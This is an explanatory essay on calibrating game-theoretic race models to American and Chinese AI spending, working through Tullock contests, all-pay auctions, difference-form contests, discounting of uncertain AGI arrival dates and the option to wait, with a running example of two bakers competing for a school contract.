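# Calibrating AI race models to American and Chinese beliefs and investment

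## The question and the parts of a race model

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which two or more rivals choose how much to spend, or when to act, to win a prize. Economists built the early ones around 1980 to study firms competing for the same patent. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). The rivals are companies or countries, usually the United States and China in the case of countries, and the prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work that people do.

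In 2026 China is spending about a sixth as much as the United States on its AI build-out, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. A common explanation is that the two countries have different goals. On *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the China specialist Kyle Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they want AI in factories, schools and hospitals, and for the most part AGI is not their overriding goal. American labs, on this account, are spending for a chance at AGI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives the economic theory behind the Chinese choice, that models tailored to particular commercial needs should pay off sooner than models at the technical frontier.

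If the explanation is right, how much would each country spend in a race model, and how far apart would their expectations have to be to produce a gap of six to one? Would the Americans spend less if they knew China did not much want the prize?

The supposition is open to dispute. CNAS (2026), a third think tank, treats how far China is pursuing AGI as an open question. Chan and his fellow guest R. David Edelman also think that the word "race" oversimplifies what the two countries are doing. Their objection matters for modelling because a race model explains only race spending, which is made to get ahead of a rival. A good deal of AI spending pays for itself through ordinary sales and would go ahead without a rival.

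### Two bakers and one contract

Two bakers, Rosa and Karl, want the same school's lunch contract. Each spends money on samples and on a better proposal, and the loser gets none of it back. (All the figures for the bakers are invented.)

Rosa and Karl are the players, and the money they spend trying to win is their effort. A contest function turns the two efforts into chances of winning. The simplest one gives each player a chance equal to their share of the total effort, so if Rosa spends $900 and Karl spends $300, Rosa has a three in four chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

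Other contest functions are possible, and choosing one means making an assumption about the world. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among AI labs in which each lab's chance of winning depends only on the gaps between arrival dates. When three labs are level, each wins a third of the time. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. With a more decisive contest function, that lab would win almost every time.

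The prize is how much more, in money, a rival believes winning is worth to it today than losing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, gives the country that develops AGI first a payoff A and the other country a smaller payoff B. B is still above zero because the second country can adopt the technology too. The prize in this game is A minus B, so a country that expects to copy the winner quickly has a small prize, however highly it values AGI.

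Effort also has a cost. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) states the whole contest in one line. For two players, where a player with prize v makes effort x against a rival's effort y, and each unit of effort costs c, the expected payoff is

v · x / (x + y) − c · x.

Both v and c can differ from player to player.

Say that winning is worth $4,800 to Rosa and $1,600 to Karl, and that a dollar of effort costs each of them a dollar. If Karl spends y, one more dollar from Rosa raises her chance of winning by y/(x + y)². She should keep adding dollars until the last one brings in exactly a dollar's worth of extra chance:

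4,800 · y / (x + y)² = 1, which gives x = √(4,800 · y) − y.

This is Rosa's best response, the choice that serves her best given what Karl does. If Karl spends $300, her best response is to spend $900. Karl's formula is the same with 1,600 in place of 4,800, and if Rosa spends $900, his best response is to spend $300. So when Rosa spends $900 and Karl spends $300, neither baker would gain by changing their own spending. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, and it is what a race model predicts.

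### Taste, information and disagreement

Karl acts on a prize a third the size of Rosa's. He might do so for three different reasons, which people who write about American and Chinese AI strategy tend to conflate.

Karl might have a different taste for the same prize. Economists use "taste" loosely here, for any real difference in what winning brings. Rosa owns a delivery van and Karl would have to hire one, so both correctly believe that the contract would earn him less.

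Or he might have different information. A cousin on the school board has told Karl something, and Rosa does not know what.

Or they might simply disagree. The contract would earn either baker $4,800, but the board still has to fund it. Rosa is sure that it will. Karl puts the chance at one in three, so his expected prize is $1,600. They have read the same minutes and argued about them, and neither has changed their mind. Rivals have heterogeneous beliefs when they hold different views about the size, likelihood or date of the same prize, and each may know that the other disagrees.

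Taste and disagreement lead to the same equilibrium, because Rosa's best response depends only on her own prize and Karl's effort. To predict his effort, she needs to know which number he is acting on. He will act the same way whether or not that number is correct, so she plans for $300 from him whether he lacks a van or doubts the board.

Whether either baker misspent money depends on why they spent different amounts. If they simply have different tastes, neither did. If they disagree about the board, at least one has misjudged the odds, and we can calculate the loss. If Karl's one in three is the true chance, Rosa's $900 leaves her an expected gain of $300, when spending about $393 against Karl's $300 would have left her $514. If the funding was always certain, Karl made the mistake. His $300 gives him an expected gain of $900, when spending $1,178 against Rosa's $900 would have given him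 about $1,543. An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell which explanation is true. Likewise, the six-to-one gap between the two countries could mean that the United States is spending too much, that China is spending too little, or that both governments and their companies are spending sensibly given different needs.

We could tell a difference in taste from a difference in belief by watching how people respond to news. Suppose the board approves the money while there is still time to spend. Karl will raise his effort if he was holding back because he doubted the board would approve it, but not if he was holding back because he has no van.

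Private information changes the equilibrium. Suppose Rosa knows only that Karl's prize is either $1,600 or $4,800, with equal chances, while Karl knows which. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) gives the general form, in which each contestant averages the chance of winning over all the efforts that rivals might make. For the bakers, this averaging raises Rosa's spending from $900 to about $995 and lowers Karl's from $300 to about $267 if his prize is $1,600. If Karl's private information concerns the board rather than his own costs, Rosa should also treat his doubts as evidence and lower her own estimate. She would not do this under open disagreement, because she has already heard his reasons and thinks them wrong.

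All three probably describe the United States and China to some degree, but open disagreement is at least plausible for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that proponents and sceptics of near-term AGI both hold defensible positions, and predicts that their disagreement will last until AGI either arrives or demonstrably fails to. These are experts, not governments, so the finding shows only that such a disagreement can persist despite a good deal of shared evidence.

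### Calibration, and why a good fit proves little

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces observed or assumed figures. Suppose an outsider sees Rosa spend $900 and Karl $300, and assumes a Tullock contest in which each dollar of effort costs one dollar. The outsider can calculate each player's prize by squaring the total spending of $1,200 and dividing by the rival's spending. This gives 1,200²/300 = $4,800 for Rosa and 1,200²/900 = $1,600 for Karl, and with these prizes the model reproduces both spending figures exactly.

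The fit would also have been exact for any other two positive figures, because two parameters were set from two numbers and no data remained to test the model. Statistical estimation uses many observations and fewer parameters, so it yields a margin of error and can show that the model is wrong. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies* deals with this kind of test when the analyst sees the efforts of contestants but not their valuations. Some patterns of effort could not arise in any equilibrium of the assumed kind, so observing one would contradict the model. The United States and China in 2026 are a single pair of rivals in a single year, which is too little data to estimate anything.

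Another explanation fits the bakers' spending equally well. Suppose the contract is worth $4,800 to both of them, but Karl has only $300 in the bank. He would like to spend more but can't. Rosa's best response to $300 is still $900, so an outsider sees the same two figures. The two explanations lead to different behavior only when something changes. If Karl is offered a loan on easy terms, he turns it down if his prize is small. If he is short of cash, he takes it, and both bakers spend $1,200. Economists call this a problem of identification, meaning whether the data can be used to distinguish one explanation or parameter value from another. Low spending alone therefore does not prove low expectations. This problem applies to China because American export controls limit the computing power that Chinese labs can get, as Chan says on the Brookings podcast.

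Published work has the same problem. Gan assumes that three racing labs each put half of their computing power into research, then solves for the contest sensitivity (how far a month's lead improves a lab's odds) that makes half each lab's best response. The answer is 0.075 a month, which means a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. But the equation contains that sensitivity only as a product with another unknown, the share of the labs' total stake that goes to the winner alone. Gan sets this share at one half before fitting. If it were a quarter, the sensitivity would double and the fit would be just as good, but a one-year lead would multiply the odds by about six. The assumed research share is therefore consistent with two very different races. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers a scenario, not estimates.

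Calibration can fail, and the failures are informative. In Gan's model, the takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it lasts 18 months at full speed. If it lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no level of contest sensitivity would make half the computing power a best response.

The source of the parameters also matters. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND report, models two rival economies and sorts its inputs by the evidence behind them. Capital's share of income is well documented, at roughly 0.30 to 0.35, so Sytsma fixes it at 0.3. The speed at which a technological lead erodes can be extrapolated from older technologies, but with much less certainty. Inputs specific to AGI have no historical record, so Sytsma runs the model thousands of times over wide ranges instead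 of picking a value. Anyone calibrating a model of an AGI race faces the same difficulty, because the size of the prize has no historical record either.

### What published models leave out

Several recent papers come close to the question about American and Chinese spending, and each lacks a different piece.

Abraham and colleagues model the right players, two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI, but they give both countries the same information and the same perceptions of the benefits and risks. They suggest that future work could include asymmetric payoffs, incomplete information, and differing perceptions of the same information, which correspond to the bakers' taste, information and disagreement. They also note that the United States may care more about developing frontier models and China more about spreading their use, and that a model could treat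 these as separate strategies, although theirs combines them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) lets two countries hold different beliefs about safety. Each thinks its own AGI would be less likely than its rival's to cause a catastrophe, but both put the same value on a safe AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, including repeated play and preemptive strikes, but its summary mentions neither unequal beliefs nor spending data. In Sytsma's model, savings and income determine investment, so expecting a larger prize does not increase it.

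Other models are about companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two identical firms and remark in a footnote that the players might also be nation states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how competing firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In Gan's model, the labs all compete for one prize, and the main figures the model is fitted to come from a worked scenario, not from anyone's financial accounts.

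The closest attempt to infer beliefs from actual spending is *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). It starts with the five largest American technology firms' capital expenditure, which was $380 billion in 2025 and is forecast to roughly double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter reason that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and they calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the investment projected through 2027. Like the outsider studying the bakers, they observe spending, assume a model, and infer the expectations behind it. But the abstract describes a bet on productivity, without a Chinese rival whose spending would change what the American firms should do.

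A search in December 2026 found no study that fits a race model with unequal beliefs about the prize to American and Chinese spending. The search consisted of only three queries of a preprint archive and one of the wider web, and it would have missed any unpublished work by governments or companies.

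## How unequal prizes produce unequal spending

In the bakers' contest, winning is worth three times as much to Rosa as to Karl, and she spends three times as much. The ratio of spending equals the ratio of prizes in any Tullock contest, and in a wide family of related contests. Under those assumptions, a six-to-one ratio in race spending implies a six-to-one ratio in prizes. The ratios don't match under other contest functions, and in some of them the side with the smaller prize spends nothing.

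### The spending ratio

Call the rivals side 1 and side 2, with prizes V1 and V2. Side 1 makes an effort x1, each unit of which costs it c1, so it spends c1·x1 in money. Its chance of winning is

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m),

and side 2's chance, p2, is whatever remains. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes Tullock's formula this way. The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a given advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. It is easiest to see in the odds, because p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^m. A side that makes twice its rival's effort has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1, odds of 4 to 1 if m is 2, and odds of about 1.4 to 1 if m is one half. The bakers competed with m equal to 1.

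Side 1 chooses x1 to make V1·p1 − c1·x1 as large as possible. Differentiating p1 shows that one more unit of effort raises it by m·p1·p2/x1. Side 1 should stop when that extra chance, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly what the unit costs:

V1 · m · p1 · p2 / x1 = c1.

Multiplying both sides by x1 gives side 1's spending, and the same steps give side 2's:

c1·x1 = m · V1 · p1 · p2 and c2·x2 = m · V2 · p1 · p2.

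For Rosa this is 1 × $4,800 × 3/4 × 1/4, or $900, as before. The two formulas differ only in the prize, so dividing one by the other leaves

c1·x1 / c2·x2 = V1 / V2.

Decisiveness and unit costs have both dropped out. As with the bakers, it makes no difference whether taste or disagreement sets the prizes apart.

If either side raises its effort by 1%, the ratio of efforts moves by about 1% in its favour. As long as only that ratio affects who wins, the increase adds the same number of percentage points to either side's chance of winning. A side with twice the prize values those points twice as much, so it raises its effort until another 1% costs it twice what another 1% costs its rival. With linear costs, that happens when it is spending twice as much.

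This argument requires only that the ratio of efforts determine each side's chance of winning, so it does not depend on Tullock's formula. Baik (2004) proves the result for contests of this kind and also shows that both sides spend the same share of their own prize, which is never more than half. Neither side will accept an expected loss, so a side with a 30% chance of winning will spend at most 30% of its prize, and its rival will spend the same share of its own. Because one side always has a chance of 50% or less, neither spends more than half.

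*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for equilibrium efforts that cover the whole family. It mentions a contest function that looks quite unlike Tullock's, in which the side making less effort wins with probability ½·(its effort / the rival's effort)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. With prizes of 2 and 1, unit costs of 1, and α of one half, the favourite spends 0.35, the underdog spends 0.18, and the favourite wins 65% of the time. In a Tullock contest with m = 1 and the same prizes and costs, they spend 0.44 and 0.22, and the favourite wins 67% of the time. Both sides spend about a fifth less under the first function, but the favourite spends twice as much as the underdog in both contests.

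### What unit costs change

Unit costs strongly affect who wins. Dividing each side's spending by its unit cost gives its effort, and the ratio of efforts is (V1/c1)/(V2/c2). A side's strength in the contest is therefore its prize divided by its unit cost. If the prizes stay at 2 and 1 but the underdog's unit cost doubles, the underdog makes a quarter of the favourite's effort instead of half, and its chance of winning falls from a third to a fifth. Both sides also spend less, 0.32 and 0.16, because the contest is more lopsided and extra effort is less likely to change the result. If the underdog's unit cost halves instead, the two sides make equal efforts and have equal chances, though the side with the larger prize spends 0.50 and the other 0.25.

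So if Chinese labs paid more than American labs for the same computing power, a Tullock contest would predict a lower chance of winning for the Chinese labs but no change in the spending gap. A limit on how much computing power they could buy at any price would instead act like Karl's shortage of cash.

The match between the spending ratio and the prize ratio depends partly on linear costs. Suppose the favourite's costs are linear, but the underdog's total cost rises with the square of its effort. A 1% increase in effort then costs the underdog about 2% of what it is already spending, so it spends half as much as it otherwise would. Even with identical prizes, the favourite would spend twice as much as the underdog. If both sides' costs rise with the square of effort, the distortion cancels and the spending ratio again equals the prize ratio.

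### The discouragement of the underdog

The ratio of spending is only half of what a race model predicts. The other half is the level, which depends on both prizes at once. With m and both unit costs equal to 1, substituting the chances of winning into the spending formulas gives

x1 = V1²·V2 / (V1 + V2)² and x2 = V1·V2² / (V1 + V2)².

Each side spends more when its own prize grows. The effect of the rival's prize depends on who is ahead. Let side 1 be the favourite, so that V1 is larger than V2. Differentiating once more,

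- the underdog's spending changes with the favourite's prize at the rate V2²·(V2 − V1)/(V1 + V2)³, which is negative;
- the favourite's spending changes with the underdog's prize at the rate V1²·(V1 − V2)/(V1 + V2)³, which is positive.

In the example, prizes of 2 for the favourite and 1 for the underdog produce spending of 0.44 and 0.22. If the favourite's prize doubles to 4, the favourite spends 0.64 and the underdog cuts back to 0.16, even though its own prize hasn't changed. Economists call this the discouragement effect. If instead the underdog's prize doubles to 2 while the favourite's stays at 2, the underdog raises its spending to 0.50, and the favourite, facing a serious rival, goes from 0.44 to 0.50 as well.

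The signs differ because each side's best response first rises and then falls as its rival spends more. Side 2's best response to x1 is √(V2·x1) − x1. It rises while x1 is below V2/4, because a weak rival takes little spending to beat and a slightly stronger one takes slightly more. Above V2/4 it falls, because each further dollar adds too little to side 2's chance of winning to be worth spending. In equilibrium the favourite, side 1, always spends more than V2/4 and the underdog spends less than V1/4, so the underdog is on the falling part of its curve and the favourite is on the rising part.

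If the United States is the favourite, it would spend less on the race if it learned that China did not much want the prize. When the underdog's prize falls from 1 to 0.5, the favourite cuts its spending from 0.44 to 0.32, and its chance of winning rises from 67% to 80%. The same logic limits how much optimism alone can raise American spending, because the favourite's spending (x1) stays below the underdog's prize (V2) however large its own prize (V1) becomes. With V2 at 1, a favourite with a prize of 10 spends 0.83, and one with a prize of 100 spends 0.98. By then the underdog spends almost nothing, so the favourite would gain little by spending more. This limit applies to race spending, not to whole data-centre budgets.

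An early lucky win can discourage effort just as unequal prizes can, even when both rivals have the same prize. Deng and colleagues find this in contests fought over many rounds. The laggard eases off because its prospects are poor, and the leader eases off because it faces less resistance. In a tug-of-war, where a side must get a set number of wins ahead, the laggard can lose heart while the finish is still far away. This discouragement arises when only the tally of wins counts, because an early lead then keeps its value. If a side must instead win many rounds in a row, one loss wipes out the leader's progress, so both sides keep fighting, and their combined effort can come close to the full value of the prize. An AI race in which each new generation of models resets the lead would therefore be more expensive than one in which leads accumulate.

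### How decisive a contest can be

The spending formulas contain a trap. They rest on each side's last dollar paying for itself, and a side can satisfy that condition while losing money on the whole venture. The underdog's expected payoff at the calculated efforts is

V2·p2 − m·V2·p1·p2 = V2·p2·(1 − m·p1),

which is negative if m·p1 is greater than 1. An underdog in that position would do better to spend nothing. With equal unit costs, 1/p1 equals 1 + (V2/V1)^m, so the underdog stays in only if

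m ≤ 1 + (V2/V1)^m.

This is the condition for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each side picks one level of effort and keeps to it. (If unit costs differ, each prize in the condition has to be divided by its side's unit cost.) Any m up to 1 satisfies the condition. The upper limit on m is 2 when the prizes are equal, about 1.38 when they are 2 and 1, and about 1.13 when one is six times the other. The more unequal the prizes, the less decisive a contest can be before the underdog wants to drop out.

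When the condition holds strictly, the model makes a single prediction, so researchers calibrating it don't have to choose among several. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that if a contest has a pure equilibrium in which either side would be strictly worse off if it deviated, it has no other equilibrium, pure or random.

Beyond the limit, no fixed pair of efforts is stable, so the sides have to randomise. If the underdog quits, the favourite can win with almost no effort, but once the favourite cuts back, the underdog wants to return. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that with equal prizes a randomised equilibrium exists for every m above 2, where the ordinary formula would give both sides an expected loss. The randomness can represent either a government choosing its budget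 at random or a rival's uncertainty about spending it cannot observe.

### When the higher bid always wins

As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which each side's effort is its bid, both sides pay their bids, and the higher bid is certain to win, however small the lead. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this kind of contest to study lobbying by groups that value the same political favour differently. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) sets out the equilibrium in full.

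With unit costs of 1 again, the underdog will never bid more than V2, so the favourite never needs to either. Each side has to randomise its bid within that range so that its rival is indifferent between the bids it could make.

Suppose the favourite bids at random, with every amount between 0 and V2 equally likely. If the underdog bids x, up to V2, it wins with probability x/V2. The prize is worth V2 to the underdog, so its expected winnings are x, and it breaks even on average whatever it bids in that range. The favourite's average bid is V2/2.

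The favourite can guarantee itself a profit of V1 − V2 by bidding V2, so every other bid it makes must earn the same. This requires the underdog to stay out with probability 1 − V2/V1 and otherwise spread its bids evenly between 0 and V2. The underdog's average spending is therefore (V2/V1) × (V2/2), or V2²/(2·V1).

If the favourite's prize is worth 2 and the underdog's is worth 1, the underdog spends nothing half the time. On average, the favourite spends 0.50 and the underdog spends 0.25, so the ratio is still two to one.

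| Contest, with prizes of 2 and 1 | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's spending | Underdog's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, m = 0.5 | 59% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Tullock, m = 1 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Tullock, m = 1.38 | 72% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| All-pay auction (averages) | 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The favourite spends V2/2 on average, which does not depend on its own prize, V1. If V1 doubles from 2 to 4, the favourite still spends 0.50 on average, whereas in the Tullock contest with m = 1 it raised its spending by almost half. Only the underdog adjusts, and it now sits out three quarters of the time and spends 0.125 on average. In a race this decisive, growing American optimism about AGI would reduce Chinese race spending and leave average American spending unchanged.

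As before, we divide each rival's prize by that rival's unit cost. Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in ability then works just like a difference in prizes. When we convert the average bids back into money, their ratio is V1 to V2, as in the Tullock contest. A third rival with a smaller prize than either of the others never bids, which fits Hillman and Riley's finding that unequal valuations keep low-valuation contenders out.

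### When the gap in effort decides

In all of these contests, $2 billion against $1 billion gives the same chances as $200 billion against $100 billion. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference in effort matters, so that a $100 billion lead counts for more than a $1 billion lead. His formula is

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(x2 − x1))),

where k plays the part of decisiveness. Economists call this a difference-form contest, or a logit contest when they mean this particular curve. A side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, which it never has in a Tullock contest against a rival that spends anything.

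One more unit of effort from side 1 raises its chance by k·p1·p2, and one more unit from side 2 raises its own chance by exactly the same amount, because either unit shifts the gap by one. With unit costs of 1, both sides would be content with their last dollar only if

V1·k·p1·p2 = 1 and V2·k·p1·p2 = 1.

If the prizes differ, both equations cannot be true. Wherever the favourite's last dollar just pays for itself, the underdog's loses money, so the underdog keeps cutting until it reaches zero. In a steady equilibrium, only the side with the larger prize spends. (With unequal unit costs, it is the side with the larger prize per unit of cost, so here dearer chips could decide who takes part at all.)

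In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to the favourite and 100 to the underdog, and k is 0.04. The favourite spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time. The underdog spends nothing and has no incentive to spend more, since it still has a 7% chance of winning and raising that chance would cost more than it is worth. In a Tullock contest with m = 1 and the same prizes, the favourite would spend 64 and the underdog 16.

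The underdog gives up only if the gap between the prizes is large enough. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, works out every case and gives them military names. If neither prize exceeds 4/k, neither side spends anything, which he calls peace. If the favourite's prize is large and the underdog's is much smaller, as in Hirshleifer's example, the underdog spends nothing, which he calls submission. In that example, the underdog would stay out until its prize rose to about 137, a little over a third of the favourite's. Above that point, the favourite spends a fixed amount and the underdog switches at random between spending nothing and outspending the favourite, which Ewerhart usually calls insurgency. When the prizes are closer still, both sides randomise, and he calls this war.

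Discouragement works differently under insurgency, where a larger prize for the favourite makes the underdog's attacks rarer but no smaller, and the favourite's own spending depends only on the underdog's prize, as in the all-pay auction. The two contests are related, since Ewerhart shows that as chance matters less in the difference-form contest, both sides' expected payoffs approach those of the all-pay auction.

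Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derives both the ratio form and the difference form from axioms, so neither is arbitrary. Choosing between them requires a judgment about the rivalry. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes under near-ideal conditions, with full information and no refuges. He thought the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, where the loser keeps something. Models of AI races use both. Fudenberg and Koh's leading example divides the prize with a contest function in the tradition of Tullock and Skaperdas, while Gan applies the difference form to arrival dates instead of money.

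The United States and China both spend heavily on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a steady equilibrium in which one side spends nothing on the race. As Hirshleifer notes, the difference form can allow both sides to spend if marginal costs rise with effort. Suppose each side's total cost rises with the square of its effort, steeply enough for a steady equilibrium to exist. Each side then raises its effort until its marginal cost equals V·k·p1·p2, so the ratio of efforts equals the ratio of prizes. Since spending is proportional to the square of effort, the spending ratio is the square of the prize ratio, and a six-to-one gap in spending would require one prize to be only about 2.4 times the other.

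## How different expected arrival dates change investment

The prize in a race model is the present value of winning. Two rivals who agree on everything AGI would bring can therefore value the prize differently if they expect AGI at different dates. The one who expects it later values the prize less, and may also do better by delaying investment until AGI looks closer.

### From a date to a prize

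Let V be what winning is worth on the day AGI arrives, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a rival marks down future gains. If a rival is certain that AGI will arrive in T years, the prize today is

V · e^(−rT).

At a discount rate of 10%, the prize is worth 61% of V to a rival who expects AGI in 5 years and 22% of V to one who expects it in 15 years. It is therefore worth 2.7 times as much to the first rival as to the second.

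Nobody is certain of the date, of course. The simplest way to allow for that is a constant hazard rate λ, which means that AGI always has the same chance of arriving in the next month, given that it has not arrived yet. Weighting the discounted prize at every possible date by the chance of that date, and adding up, gives

V · λ / (r + λ).

The median date is 0.69/λ years away, so a median of 5 years means a hazard rate of 13.9% a year and a median of 15 years means 4.6%. The prizes are now 58% and 32% of V, so the first is only 1.8 times the second.

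The ratio falls because the late believer no longer rules out an early arrival. Someone with a median of 15 years gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within 5 years, and those early dates account for just over half of the prize. Uncertainty also adds very late dates, but they lower the prize by less than the early dates raise it, because discounting has already removed most of the value by year 15. Moving the arrival from year 15 to year 5 adds 38% of V, while moving it to year 25 removes only 14%. The early believer has less to gain from still earlier dates, and their prize falls from 61% to 58% of V.

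| Discount rate | Prize ratio, certain dates of 5 and 15 years | Prize ratio, medians of 5 and 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 2.2 |

If hazard rates are constant, the prize ratio cannot exceed the ratio of the hazard rates, which is 3 here, however impatient the rivals are. So in a Tullock contest, these medians alone could not produce a six-to-one gap in race spending.

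Two adjustments move these ratios in opposite directions. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, values a research project with the same formula but lets the value of the patent grow at a yearly rate μ, which changes the denominator to r + λ − μ. If the value of winning the AGI race grows by 4% a year, delay reduces its present value by less, and the two ratios at a 10% discount rate fall from 2.7 and 1.8 to 1.8 and 1.6. The second adjustment is needed because a constant hazard rate implies that AGI will arrive eventually. If the late believer instead sees a 50% chance that it never will, and holds the 15-year median only for the case where it does, the prize is worth half as much to them and the original constant-hazard ratio rises from 1.8 to 3.7.

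The hazard formula also implies, oddly, that people would rather receive a fixed sum at a random date than at the average of the possible dates. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) reports an experiment with real payments in which almost all subjects violated this prediction. Someone who cared only about the average date would treat medians of 5 and 15 years as averages of 7.2 and 21.6 years, because the distribution has a long tail, and the prize ratio would be 4.2. We don't know whether governments and companies share the subjects' dislike of uncertain dates, but the same two forecasts can imply quite different prizes depending on that attitude.

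### Returns earned along the way

A data centre gives its owner a chance at AGI, and from the day it opens, the owner can also sell computing power and AI services or use them to cut costs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $100 billion on data centres. They earn $30 billion a year at first, after running costs, and this income shrinks by 20% a year as the chips age. At a discount rate of 10%, the income is worth 30/(0.10 + 0.20), or $100 billion, so someone who thinks AGI will never arrive would break even. If the income started at $24 billion instead, it would be worth $80 billion, and the investment would break even only if the improvement in the company's chance of winning the race were worth the remaining $20 billion.

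We can put this into the Tullock contest. Say that each dollar of spending brings back s dollars of ordinary income, in today's money, so that its net cost is 1 − s. With m equal to 1, a side's net cost in equilibrium is its prize times both sides' chances of winning, V·p1·p2, as before. Its total spending is therefore

V · p1 · p2 / (1 − s).

A side that recovers 80 cents of each dollar it spends has total spending of five times its net cost. The early believer, whose median is 5 years, has a prize 1.8 times as large as that of the late believer, whose median is 15 years. But if the early believer recovers 50 cents of each dollar and the late believer recovers 75, the late believer spends about 9% more in total.

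The formula breaks down as s approaches 1, because a company would make spending that pays for itself even without a race. In practice each further data centre earns less than the one before, so a company can build until ordinary income no longer covers the cost of another, then decide how much race spending to add. Inferring expected dates from total spending therefore requires knowing what the spending earns, since a company with a large budget could still believe AGI is decades away.

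### The option to wait

So far, the side that expects a later arrival has spent less only because a distant prize is worth less today. Waiting can also be valuable if spending is hard to reverse and better evidence is coming.

In a new version of the baker example, the school is building a canteen, and whoever supplies it will need a special oven that costs $1,000. If the canteen opens next year, the oven will bring in $3,000 in today's money. If the opening is delayed by many years, the oven will be scrap by then. Rosa thinks there is a 90% chance that the canteen will open next year, and Karl thinks there is a 50% chance. In a few months, the state of the building will show which will happen. Either baker could still buy an oven then, but waiting would reduce the value of the whole deal by 10%.

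If Karl buys now, his expected gain is 0.5 × 3,000 − 1,000, or $500. If he waits, he buys only if the canteen is on schedule, and his expected gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,000), or $900. He should wait, even though he would expect a profit from buying now. Rosa's expected gain is $1,700 if she buys now and $1,620 if she waits, so she buys. She is already so confident the canteen will be on schedule that waiting for the news would cost her more than it would save her.

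If Karl bought now, he would be making the mistake of investing whenever benefits exceed costs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that this rule leaves out the value of keeping the option open, which can be large for reasonable parameter values. A government or company that doubts AGI is near is in Karl's position if it expects the next few years of research to settle the question. If it expects the evidence to stay ambiguous, it gains much less by waiting.

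Karl's plan also depends on being able to catch up. Suppose a baker who starts late gets only half the orders, so the oven brings in $1,500 instead of $3,000. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 500, or $225, and Karl does better by buying now. Waiting and buying now are worth the same if he keeps about 70% of the orders.

A firm that falls behind in a technology race may be unable to catch up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can make its rivals give up. Whether it can do this depends on whether a rival with a longer expected time to discovery can overtake it. For AGI, a late starter might also catch up by copying the leader, which would reduce the disadvantage of waiting to invest.

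### The fear of being pre-empted

Now suppose that Rosa may sign an exclusive contract while Karl watches the building work, and that if the canteen is on schedule, there is a one in three chance she has already signed. Waiting is then worth $600 to Karl instead of $900, so his gain from waiting falls from $400 to $100. The gain disappears once the chance that she has signed passes 44%.

Karl takes Rosa's behaviour as given here. When both rivals can choose their dates, pressure on one to move early increases the pressure on the other. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses this for two firms, and *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) gives a numerical example. In that example, a new technology costs 1 today and gets about 8% cheaper every year. A firm earns 0.03 a year while it alone has the technology,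 and each firm earns 0.012 a year once both have it. The discount rate is 2%.

In the model with these numbers, a firm whose rival had promised to go second would adopt after about 15 years, and the rival would follow after about 26. Without the promise, the rival would rather adopt just before year 15, so the firm would rather adopt just before that, and so on. The undercutting stops at about year 7, when the technology is still so expensive that going first is worth no more than going second. Neither firm gains from the undercutting, and each earns about a fifth less than the leader would have earned with the promise.

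But Fudenberg and Tirole also show that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late instead of pre-empting each other. In Steg's other illustration, each firm already earns 0.006 a year from the old technology, and a firm that has the new one alone earns only 0.022. There is then an equilibrium in which both firms wait about 35 years and adopt together.

Weeds studies the same problem in a research race, which resembles the race to AGI more closely. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start a project. Discovery then comes at random with a constant hazard rate, the winner takes the whole patent, and the patent's value fluctuates over time. A firm that waits risks its rival finishing first, but once both are working, they have an equal chance of winning regardless of who started first.

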